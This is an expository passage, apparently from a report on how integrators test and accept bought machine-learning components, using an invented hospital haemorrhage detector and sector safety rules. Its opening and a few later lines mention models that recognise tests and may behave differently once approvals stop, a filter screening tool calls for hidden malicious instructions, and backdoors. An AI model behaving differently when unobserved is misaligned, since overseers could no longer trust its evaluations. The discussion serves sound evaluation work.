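A silent run largely avoids the problem for models that only read and answer, because the inputs are real. The problem can return when the integrator has to invent replies from tools. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that inconsistent replies can reveal a simulation, even one built from real conversations. For a model that takes actions, the most informative figures may therefore come from the stage when it proposes real actions for staff to approve, though it may behave differently again once the approvals stop.

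The integrator can also run the same cases with and without a sentence saying that they are a test, as peralice did. A large difference is a good reason to distrust the earlier results, but a small one offers limited reassurance because the model may have recognised the test both times.

The haemorrhage detector doesn't raise this concern in practice, because it receives only scans, and it receives the same kind of scans during the silent run as it will afterwards.

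## What component results imply for the whole system

Suppose that a car's pedestrian detector misses 5% of frames, meaning that it overlooks a pedestrian in one camera image out of 20. The car fails to brake only if the detector misses the same person in ten frames in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of that is:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000

or about once in 10 trillion encounters. Now suppose that the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because they wear dark coats at night, and never misses anyone else. The car then fails to brake in 5% of encounters. A test on single frames gives the detector the same score both times.

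Real detectors probably fall in between. If a detector always misses 1% of pedestrians, and misses the others at random in about 4% of frames, its overall miss rate is still 5%. The car fails in almost exactly 1% of encounters, because the random misses contribute almost nothing. The integrator therefore needs to know how many pedestrians the detector misses persistently, which it can measure by testing on whole video sequences and counting each encounter as one test case.

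The single-frame score still puts an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The car fails only when the detector misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row, which includes the first frame. So if the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the first frame, the car fails in at most 5% of encounters. How far below 5% the failure rate is depends on how the errors in different frames are related.

Different parts of a system can also fail on the same cases. The invented hospital's model misses about 70 of every 1,000 haemorrhages. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 30. If their misses are independent, about 2 of the 1,000 will be missed by both, but that number could be as high as 30 if both tend to miss the same faint bleeds.

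### Outputs that change later inputs

A steering model's outputs affect its next inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from further left. Offline testing, which runs the model on recorded video, can't reproduce this because the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the model does. In online testing, the model's outputs steer a real or simulated car.

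*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of testing on three publicly available steering models. The researchers used 90 simulated scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values among 32 features such as weather, speed and road shape. A model passed a scenario offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The researchers chose limits that roughly correspond, since a car pointing 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

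The results for all three models together were:

| | Passed online | Failed online |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the model. Failing offline was a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 offline failures also failed online. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit. Passing offline did little to predict success online, because 77% of the 194 offline passes failed there, not much lower than the 83% online failure rate for all 270 results.

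In one scenario, the steering error never reached 1°, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Average error measures the size of mistakes but not their direction. A model that always steers 1° too far left will leave the lane, while one that alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right has the same average error and stays roughly on course.

Ul Haq and colleagues hoped to find conditions, such as straight roads, under which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, could replace the online one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. When they checked the simulator against real video, the models' errors on matching stretches differed by an average of 2° or less.

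These models came from a public competition in 2016, and they steered with no other safeguard. A better model, or a car with a separate lane-keeping system, might pass both tests more often. The haemorrhage detector should have much less of this problem, because flagging one patient's scan hardly changes the next patient's scan. Its offline results are therefore a better guide to how often it will flag haemorrhages in use, though not to how soon radiologists will read the flagged scans.

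### Settings, position and people

The measured sensitivity of 93% no longer applies if the hospital raises the alarm threshold after acceptance.

A component's place in the system can also limit what it contributes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a filter from their own group that screens a language model's tool calls for hidden malicious instructions. Simple checks handle the clear cases, and a trained classifier judges the borderline ones. The researchers replaced the classifier's verdicts with a constant and found that this could change at most 152 of 25,000 final decisions, all of them on attacks. A perfect classifier therefore could not have let through any more harmless requests. When they installed a much stronger classifier, the filter's results barely changed.

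The hospital can do something similar before paying for a more accurate model. It now knows which of last month's patients had a haemorrhage, so it can replay that month's scans once with no flags and once with perfect flags, and calculate how long those patients would have waited in each case. If the two waiting times are nearly the same because the department reads every scan within minutes, a better model won't help much.

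The system's results also depend on how people respond to the model. Suppose the model flags 930 of the 1,000 haemorrhages in a year and radiologists open 95% of flagged scans promptly, so about 884 patients benefit. If false alarms lead radiologists to open only 70% promptly, the number falls to 651, though the model hasn't changed. A less sensitive model that flags 880 haemorrhages would help 836 patients if radiologists trusted it enough to keep opening 95% of flagged scans promptly.

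### Models that tie on a test

The same training data and procedure can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification and show that such models can behave quite differently in use (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

For example, two haemorrhage models might each flag 279 of the hospital's 300 cases. One has learned to recognise the shape of a bleed, while the other relies more on brightness. If the hospital then buys a scanner that produces slightly darker images, the second model starts missing more bleeds. Testing both models on more scans from the old scanners would not have revealed this difference, because both methods work on those images.

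The hospital has a better chance of telling the two models apart if it deliberately changes the brightness of the scans, as in an environmental test. It can also compare which patients each model misses. If the models mostly miss different patients, they are probably using different features, even though their scores are equal. Even if they miss the same patients, they may still differ in some way that doesn't show up on the current scans.

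### Can model tests say anything about deployment?

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turned concerns of this kind into a general argument about language models. Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The argument, from the University of Oxford, uses a simple formula:

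B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour in use and M is the model's weights. S is everything built around the model, such as its instructions, memory, tools and user interface. C is the context, including the users, the task and the people who oversee it.

In the paper's example, two medical services run the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. The services behave differently, but no test of the model alone can distinguish them.

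To test the idea, the researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 questions left out information that a good answer would need. Two raters, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities. One was how well the answer helped the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. These are the average scores for that quality on the 12 incomplete questions:

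| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to ask for details first | Told to propose a plan first | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions gave Claude a perfect score and had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with the plain chatbot. An integrator who replaces one model with another therefore can't assume the same instructions will still work.

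The experiment is small, with 12 transcripts in each cell, and it varied only the instructions. No real users took part, so it can't show whether users checked the answers. Still, Claude's scores are a clear counterexample, which is enough to establish that the model alone does not determine the behaviour.

Model tests are still informative. M is one of the formula's three inputs, and the three models scored 2.00, 0.33 and 0.50 under the same instructions. For GPT-4o, the plain chatbot's score would have predicted the other three scores exactly. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that model-level evidence remains useful for what it measures, and they ask developers to report the instructions and context along with the score.

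They also propose a rule that evidence from one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a higher level. The rule makes more sense as a warning about how much to claim. It would be wrong as a limit on performance, because a system can do better than its component. A car that brakes unless its detector misses ten frames in a row can be far safer than one would expect from the detector's score, and Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the instructions changed.

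Outside evaluators held similar views in September 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says a system has more sources of variation than a model, and several interacting systems have more still. But Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another non-profit, says evaluations are among the best safety evidence the industry has.

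Evaluators often lack the time to test many settings. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, had four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An integrator can partly make up for this, since it has to test the model with only one set of instructions, tools and users.

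### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Integrators need a way to get from component results to a conclusion about the system. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this by dividing the proof into two parts:

1. The rest of the system is safe as long as the component's outputs satisfy an assumption A.
2. The component's outputs do satisfy A.

If both statements are true, the whole system is safe. Engineers can check the first without the component and the second without the rest of the system. Deriving a model's requirements from the system's hazards is an informal way of looking for A.

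*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find A automatically. Its example is an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

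The researchers first checked the controller with perfect estimates, which reveals faults unrelated to the network. The computer then worked backwards from the unsafe states, ruling out every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, the least demanding A that keeps the aircraft safe.

The weakest assumption indicates how much a design depends on its component. Suppose the hospital wants every scan read within 24 hours, and its radiologists achieve this whatever order the scans come in. The design then doesn't have to assume anything about the model. But if the hospital wants most haemorrhages read within half an hour, the design must assume that the model finds most of them quickly.

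The second statement is the difficult one because nobody can yet prove that a large network will satisfy A for every image a real camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using A as a monitor that checks the network's outputs during operation and intervenes when a sequence of them violates A. Such a monitor usually has access only to the network's estimates and not the aircraft's true position, so it has to use a stricter version of A and will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

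### From TaxiNet's error table to the aircraft

If the engineers can't show that the component always satisfies A, they can instead calculate how often its errors lead to danger. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet. They considered the aircraft unsafe if it moved more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35° away from it. The calculation has five steps:

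1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions into five classes and its headings into three.
2. Run the network on images whose true classes are known, here 11,108 of them, and count every kind of error.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities.
4. Write the controller and the aircraft's movement as simple rules, such as "if the aircraft seems to be on the line but heading left, turn right".
5. Combine the probabilities and the rules into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, and calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

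The error table for the heading was:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network often mistakes straight for left, and the controller responds by turning right. Including errors in the estimated position, there is a 26.6% chance that the first step leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. The network recognises a rightward heading only about half the time, so the first mistake makes further mistakes more likely. There is then a 3.7% chance that the controller turns the aircraft further right, past the 35° limit. The probability of this two-step sequence is 26.6% × 3.7%, or about 1%.

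The researchers also tested a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images, after which the system takes another picture. Carrying the published probabilities and rules through more steps gives these results:

| | Off the taxiway, no guard | Off the taxiway, with guard | Turned too far, no guard | Turned too far, with guard |
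|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| After 10 steps | 7.9% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |

The network's accuracy on the images that the guard let through was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on all the images. These modest improvements roughly halved the risk to the simulated aircraft. Nobody could have predicted the size of that reduction from the accuracy figures alone.

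The simulated aircraft moves in a few coarse steps, so the percentages say little about Boeing's real one. They also depend on several assumptions:

- **The images represent future use.** Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images stays the same over time.
- **Each step brings a new, independent error.** If the sun dazzles the camera for ten steps, the errors will be related, as they are for the pedestrians in dark coats. The guard has the same weakness. If a rejected image says nothing about the next one, ten rejections in a row occur about once in 30 million attempts, but in thick fog they might be common.
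- **Errors in position and heading are independent of each other.** The researchers made this assumption to keep the model simple, and note that a joint error table would be more precise.
- **The error rates are accurate.** The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The researchers calculated margins of error for the whole system, but only for very short runs, because longer ones exceeded their two-hour limit.

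Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore made a separate error table for each lighting condition, and their method can bound the risk even when the order of the conditions is unknown.

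A single combined table can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all journeys take place in the dark. The combined accuracy is then about 73%, and at that rate five wrong estimates in a row would occur about 0.16% of the time. With separate tables, the figure is 2.1% in the dark and almost zero in bright light, or about 1% overall. The combined table understates the risk by a factor of nearly seven, even if errors are independent within each lighting condition.

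Engineers can also make the model of the component deliberately pessimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced single probabilities with ranges and tried the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator. Any such result still holds only under its assumptions, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, stresses that a component's probabilistic guarantee must keep those assumptions when engineers combine it with others.

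The hospital can do a much simpler version in a spreadsheet. Suppose that 30% of unflagged haemorrhages wait more than an hour, and 5% of flagged ones do. With 93% sensitivity, the share of haemorrhage patients who wait more than an hour is:

0.07 × 0.30 + 0.93 × 0.05 = 6.8%

If the model misses more haemorrhages at night, when the queue is longest, perhaps 60% of the missed patients will wait that long, and the total rises to 8.9%. Even if all of them waited that long, the total would be 11.7%. A hospital that can tolerate 12% therefore does not need to know when the misses occur, provided the other figures are right, but a hospital that can tolerate only 8% does.

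### A complete safety case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how much work a full safety case takes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper makes this argument for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator. SMIRK recognises pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used object detector, and has a second check to catch inputs unlike its training data.

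The team followed AMLAS, the six-stage method by Hawkins and colleagues, and could complete every stage because it had developed the detector itself. An integrator that buys a model would have to divide the stages with the supplier:

| Stage | What the safety case has to establish | Who can supply the evidence for a bought model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | Integrator |
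| 2. Requirements | What the model must achieve in its operating domain | Integrator |
| 3. Data | That the training and test data match those requirements | Mostly the supplier |
| 4. Training | That the trained model meets the requirements on internal test data | Supplier |
| 5. Verification | That it also meets them on data that had no influence on training | Both, with the integrator using its own data |
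| 6. Integration | That the whole system meets its safety requirements | Integrator |

The sixth stage is necessary even if the model passes the fifth. The car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, the brakes and the software may work as designed, but the car can still hit someone because the detector misses them in the rain. Borg and colleagues therefore tested both the detector on stored images and the complete braking system in simulation, partly in response to the findings of Ul Haq and colleagues.

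The method calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The safety case was large even though the team kept SMIRK's operating domain as small as possible. Choosing the formula for selecting the best trained model also turned out to involve safety decisions, because the formula determines how different kinds of error trade off against each other. The object detection measures were so unintuitive that the team needed internal training to use them.

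The team also found that simulation particularly limits the value of negative examples, the images that should not trigger braking. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put into it, while a real street has shadows, posters, litter and other things that might look like a person. An integrator that relies on simulated tests should therefore also measure false alarms on real recordings.

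## What safety and sector rules accept as evidence

Engineers were buying parts for reactors, cars and aircraft long before anyone sold trained models, and their industries developed rules for accepting parts designed by someone else. Like the invented hospital, buyers in these industries must decide whether passing tests is enough, or whether they also need to know how the supplier made the part and how it has performed elsewhere. For software, most of the rules require more than tests.

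### Nuclear power: four ways to accept a part

US nuclear plants normally use safety equipment made under a strict quality assurance programme. Fewer companies now run such programmes, so plants also buy ordinary commercial parts and put them through a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. eCFR's *Definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires dedication to give reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function.

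The organisation doing the work first lists the part's critical characteristics, the properties it must verify to get that assurance. For a circuit breaker, one of them might be how quickly it opens. NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a 2023 procedure for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes four methods of verification:

1. **Tests and inspections.** The buyer examines the part after delivery.
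2. **Supplier survey.** The buyer checks that the supplier has quality controls for the characteristic in question and follows them.
3. **Source verification.** The buyer watches the manufacture or testing at the supplier's site, for example because only the supplier has the necessary equipment.
4. **Performance record.** The buyer relies on documented results from earlier use.

The regulations require inspections, tests or analyses after delivery, "supplemented as necessary" by the other methods. A plant can accept a simple part on tests alone. It can't rely on only a part number and a certificate, and it must combine a performance record with at least one other method. The regulations also exclude parts with a critical characteristic that nobody can verify once the part is finished. A similar rule for models, read strictly, would stop a hospital from accepting any sealed product if "contains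 no backdoor" were one of its critical characteristics.

The procedure was designed for mechanical and electrical parts. In 1996 the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, adapted it for equipment that contains software. EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) sorts critical characteristics into three groups. For the haemorrhage model they might be:

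- **Physical:** the exact version of the product and the computer it runs on.
- **Performance:** its sensitivity, its specificity, the time from scan to flag, and the error message for a scan it can't process.
- **Dependability:** the quality of its design, and how the supplier controls changes and reports problems.

Tests and inspections usually can't verify the third group on their own. Software faults are design errors present from the start, and to judge how many remain, a buyer needs to know how carefully the supplier worked. EPRI concludes that no single method is enough for digital equipment, and that many devices need tests, a supplier survey and a performance record. Source verification can't establish how well existing software was written or how well a pretrained model was trained, because nobody can observe work that is already finished.

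EPRI also lists the conditions an operating history must meet to count as evidence. The history must be successful, cover enough units and years, and come from similar equipment used in a similar way. It must also be documented, including the versions in use and the problems reported. Wide adoption alone, as with Epic's sepsis model, would not meet these conditions.

Supplier surveys are expensive, and EPRI warns that suppliers will probably do little extra for nuclear customers, who make up a small part of their market. A hospital buying a general-purpose language model is in a similar position. Certificates partly solve this problem for nuclear plants. NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, a draft of the guide announced in the Federal Register (2022), explains that plants may treat a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508, an international safety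 standard, as a form of supplier survey. The certifying body examines the product's design, manufacture and field failures, so the plant only has to check the certifying body from time to time instead of surveying every supplier. A similar certificate for models could save hospitals a lot of repeated work, if there were a suitable standard to certify them against.

### Industrial control and cars

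IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It allows existing software to be reused in a safety function by one of three routes: the supplier followed the standard from the beginning, the software is proven in use, or somebody assesses its development afterwards. Software cannot qualify just by passing the buyer's tests. All three routes also require a safety manual that describes the software and how to use it safely.

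ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for cars, lets a carmaker qualify an existing software component by showing that the component meets its requirements in normal and fault conditions. The carmaker also needs evidence about how the supplier developed the component.

A supplier can also develop a part without a particular car in mind, which the standard calls a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and shows that the part is safe if they hold, and the carmaker checks that they do. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. If the supplier of a pedestrian detector assumes that the car also uses radar to detect obstacles, its safety evidence doesn't apply to a car without radar.

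These methods are difficult to apply to a model because ISO 26262 depends on careful development more than on measured error rates. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the standard's methods would still work. They gave a method one point if the standard recommends it and two if it highly recommends it, then averaged the results over the standard's four levels of risk:

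| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can understand how the software works | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot understand how the software works | 26% | 97% |

Verification here includes inspecting the design and reading the code. A large neural network has neither a complete specification nor an understandable design, so presumably even fewer of the methods apply to it than each row suggests. The scores count methods and don't measure how many accidents each method prevents, but they show why a carmaker can't simply apply the old checklist to a neural network.

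*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes five ways to fit models into these standards. The most common is a separate monitor that detects danger and then stops the system or substitutes a safe output. If the monitor is independent enough, the safety requirement applies to the monitor instead of the model, and the carmaker can treat the model as an ordinary component. For example, a simple distance sensor might stop a warehouse robot whenever anything comes too close, whatever the robot's vision model detects.

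A monitor works well when a simple device can recognise the danger. Monitoring is much harder for a car that must brake for pedestrians but not for plastic bags, because the monitor may need its own model. Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest using three or more different models, trained by separate teams on different data. But separately trained models may still fail together, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

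In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 to AI and covers the data used for training and testing. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues to meet an urgent need before a full standard is agreed.

### Why retraining undermines a proven-in-use claim

A proven-in-use claim uses a component's past performance to predict its future performance. Morikawa and Matsubara list five approaches and credit only this one with supporting both the development process and the outputs. It suits a model whose weights never change, because each user's experience is evidence about the same model.

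Retraining creates a different component. Suppose version 1 of the haemorrhage model flags 930 of 1,000 haemorrhages. The supplier adds scans from a new type of scanner to the training data and retrains the model. Version 2 flags 940 of the same 1,000, finding 50 that version 1 missed but missing 40 that version 1 found. Those 40 misses would not appear in version 1's record, however many years it covers.

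When engineers change ordinary software, they can often tell which parts of the program the change affects. If a programmer corrects how a report prints the date, the calculation of a drug dose probably still works. But retraining can change nearly all of a model's weights at once. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must validate the whole system again after retraining because they can't analyse the effects in enough detail.

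The amount of experience required makes this a serious problem. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 requires a candidate to show at 70% confidence that it causes fewer than one safety-related incident in a billion hours. Without any incidents, that takes:

−ln(0.30) ÷ 0.000000001 ≈ 1.2 billion hours

A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, need three years to collect the required 1.2 billion hours. If the supplier retrains the model every six months, each version collects 200 million hours, a sixth of the requirement. For functions at the two middle levels of risk, the standard requires a tenth as many hours, which the same cars would collect in less than four months. Each version could then reach the total before the next retraining, but it would still start with no record.

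The old record is still some evidence about the supplier. If ten earlier versions all performed well, the eleventh probably will too, but Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of argument from similar products too weak to support claims of very low failure rates.

Using the same model in a different setting can weaken the claim. A hospital with different scanners, for example, can't rely fully on another hospital's experience. The claim also depends on someone having noticed and recorded the failures. A bad model can have a perfect record if radiologists never report the haemorrhages it misses.

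### Medical devices: software of unknown provenance

In IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) includes widely available software that was not developed for use in a medical device. An operating system inside an infusion pump is a typical example.

The standard doesn't require the original developer to have followed medical rules. Instead, it gives the device manufacturer a list of duties, which Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, summarise. The manufacturer must:

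- specify the functions, performance and hardware that the device needs from the SOUP
- plan how to integrate and test it
- analyse the risks it creates, and repeat the analysis when it changes
- keep checking the list of known faults that its developer publishes
- keep a register of all the SOUP in the device.

Stirbu and colleagues propose applying these rules to models too. They argue that a third-party model technically counts as SOUP whether the device includes it as a software library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data. The supplier of the haemorrhage detector might therefore be an integrator itself, because if it built the detector on an image model from a public hub, that model would be SOUP and the supplier would have to manage its risks.

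They also want more documentation than SOUP usually comes with. The model's developer should describe at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions based on its output. If a validation data set is available, the manufacturer should use it to check that the model works correctly after integration. The manufacturer may also need access to the training data to check that its monitoring suits the model.

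The proposal is a short paper and includes no trial on a real device. The duty to check known faults is probably the hardest to transfer to models. A software developer can publish a notice that version 4.2 crashes when a file name is too long, but a model's developer can't list every scan that the model will misread. The developer could, however, publish the kinds of scan that the model often misreads.

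### Aircraft

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, a company seeking certification must meet the same objectives for bought software as for new software. It must also fill any gaps in the supplier's records. A documented service history can help fill them if the certification authority agrees.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Besides test results, it calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer managed the data and training properly and that the model works on new inputs. An integrator that buys a finished model would have to get most of this evidence from its supplier. The standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Until authorities recognise such a standard,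 companies must agree with them case by case on what evidence to provide.

### Banks

Banks use models to estimate credit losses, detect fraud and set prices, and they buy many of these models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually cited as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that US regulators had used since 2011. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

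The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, treats tests as one part of validation. A bank should also understand a bought model's design, the data behind it and its theoretical basis. Once the model is in use, the bank should keep comparing its outputs with what happens. For a credit model, this means checking how many borrowers in each risk group repay their loans. If the bank adapts the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

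The guidance applies the same principles even when vendors keep their code, data and methods secret, but it doesn't explain how a bank can judge a design it can't see. Banks normally validate a model before using it. The guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank takes account of the model's limitations, for example by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

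The guidance for banks is weaker than the rules for reactors. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chat models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. It covers a neural network that predicts loan defaults but not a language model that drafts the bank's replies to customers. Banks must decide for themselves which controls suit the excluded systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

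### What EU law makes suppliers disclose

Many of these rules require evidence that only the supplier has, and the supplier may refuse to share it. The EU's AI Act gives some integrators a right to some of this evidence.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to give information about them to companies that want to build them into their own systems. This includes each model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The minimum list doesn't include test results, so an integrator that wants those should ask for them in the contract. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rule took effect. Open-source models with public weights are exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them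 as a systemic risk. An integrator that downloads an open-source model may therefore have no right to this information.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will give. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

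Article 25 also gives the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A hospital that uses a finished product unchanged normally doesn't take on those duties, but it can't use Article 25 to demand information from the maker of a model inside the product.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | Evidence accepted for bought software or models | Does operating history count? | Who answers for the result |
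|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Tests after delivery, usually combined with a supplier survey and a performance record | Yes, with at least one other method | The organisation that carries out the dedication |
| Industrial control | Development to the standard, proven use or a later assessment, plus a safety manual | Yes, as one of three routes | The company that builds the software into the safety system |
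| Cars | Tests against requirements and evidence about development, or a supplier's safety case whose assumptions hold | Yes, over a set number of hours | The carmaker, which can assign some of the work to suppliers |
| Medical devices | Requirements, integration tests, risk analysis and checks of known faults | It can inform the risk analysis | The device manufacturer |
| Aircraft | The same objectives as for new software | Yes, for some objectives and with the authority's agreement | The company seeking certification |
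| Banks | Validation of the design, data and performance, followed by monitoring | Yes, through comparison with actual outcomes | The bank |

In most of these sectors, the organisation that uses the component must justify accepting it, even if the supplier holds most of the evidence. Nuclear power is a partial exception, because a manufacturer or an outside company can do the dedication. Whichever company does the dedication must then report any defects and keep auditable records.

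### Stretching the old rules or writing new ones

Stirbu and colleagues favour extending existing rules, and the nuclear industry offers a precedent. When plants began buying equipment that contained software, EPRI kept the dedication procedure and added dependability to the list of characteristics to verify. The NRC accepted this approach. Regulators could apply their existing procedures to models and add a group of characteristics covering training data.

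Existing rules also suit bought models because SOUP and commercial-grade dedication both cover parts whose supplier didn't develop them for this use and may not have followed the industry's own rules. Inspectors and manufacturers already know the procedures, and a device that contains both ordinary software and a model can go through one process instead of two.

The main argument for separate rules is that the old ones assume careful work will produce correct software. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a model can give wrong outputs even if its developers follow every step of a reliable process. They also believe that current safety standards don't allow requirements that are only probably met. The hospital's requirement of 90% sensitivity is an example.

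Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue that a specification covers every permitted input, including untested ones, while a training set contains only examples. Rules for models therefore need to address matters that ordinary software standards hardly cover, such as whether the data include enough rare but dangerous situations.

The two sides are closer than they might seem, because Salay and Czarnecki adapt ISO 26262 rather than reject it. They go through every software development requirement in it and add new ones where machine learning leaves a gap, such as partial specifications, which state some of what a model must do without defining every correct answer. One for a pedestrian detector might be that a person visible in two images taken a fraction of a second apart can't be missing from a third taken between them.

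Regulators should probably keep the parts of the old rules that don't depend on how the software works, such as naming who is responsible, setting requirements for the intended use, controlling versions and reporting faults. They would then need new rules on data, acceptable error rates and retraining. The new rules will help integrators only if suppliers have to share the evidence, because a hospital can measure a model's sensitivity itself but can't reconstruct how the supplier chose its training scans.

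## Deciding, and testing again after a change

After testing, the integrator can accept the component, accept it with conditions, or reject it. The test evidence covers one version in one setting, so the integrator should also write down which later changes would void the acceptance.

### Accept, accept with conditions, or reject

The invented hospital's model passed its main test, missing 21 of 300 haemorrhages. But it found only 78% of the haemorrhages on scanner C, and its sensitivity fell sharply on slices thicker than 5 mm. The hospital could reasonably accept the model on condition that it is not used on scans from scanner C or scans with slices thicker than 5 mm.

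The system should enforce such conditions wherever possible. The hospital can set up its image network so that scans from scanner C never reach the model. If radiologists were only told to ignore flags from that scanner, they would probably forget when busy.

A model that failed its test shouldn't be accepted with conditions based on the same test results. Suppose the model had missed 30 of the 300 haemorrhages, and the hospital noticed that it would have passed if scans from the worst scanner were left out. One scanner always has the worst results, partly by chance, so leaving it out makes almost any model look better. The hospital would need to test the model on new scans from the other two scanners before accepting it for them.

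A model that fails the test may still be adequate, but the hospital loses little by rejecting it, because its radiologists can keep reading scans in the present order. An integrator that urgently needs the component has more reason to pay for a larger test.

### The acceptance record

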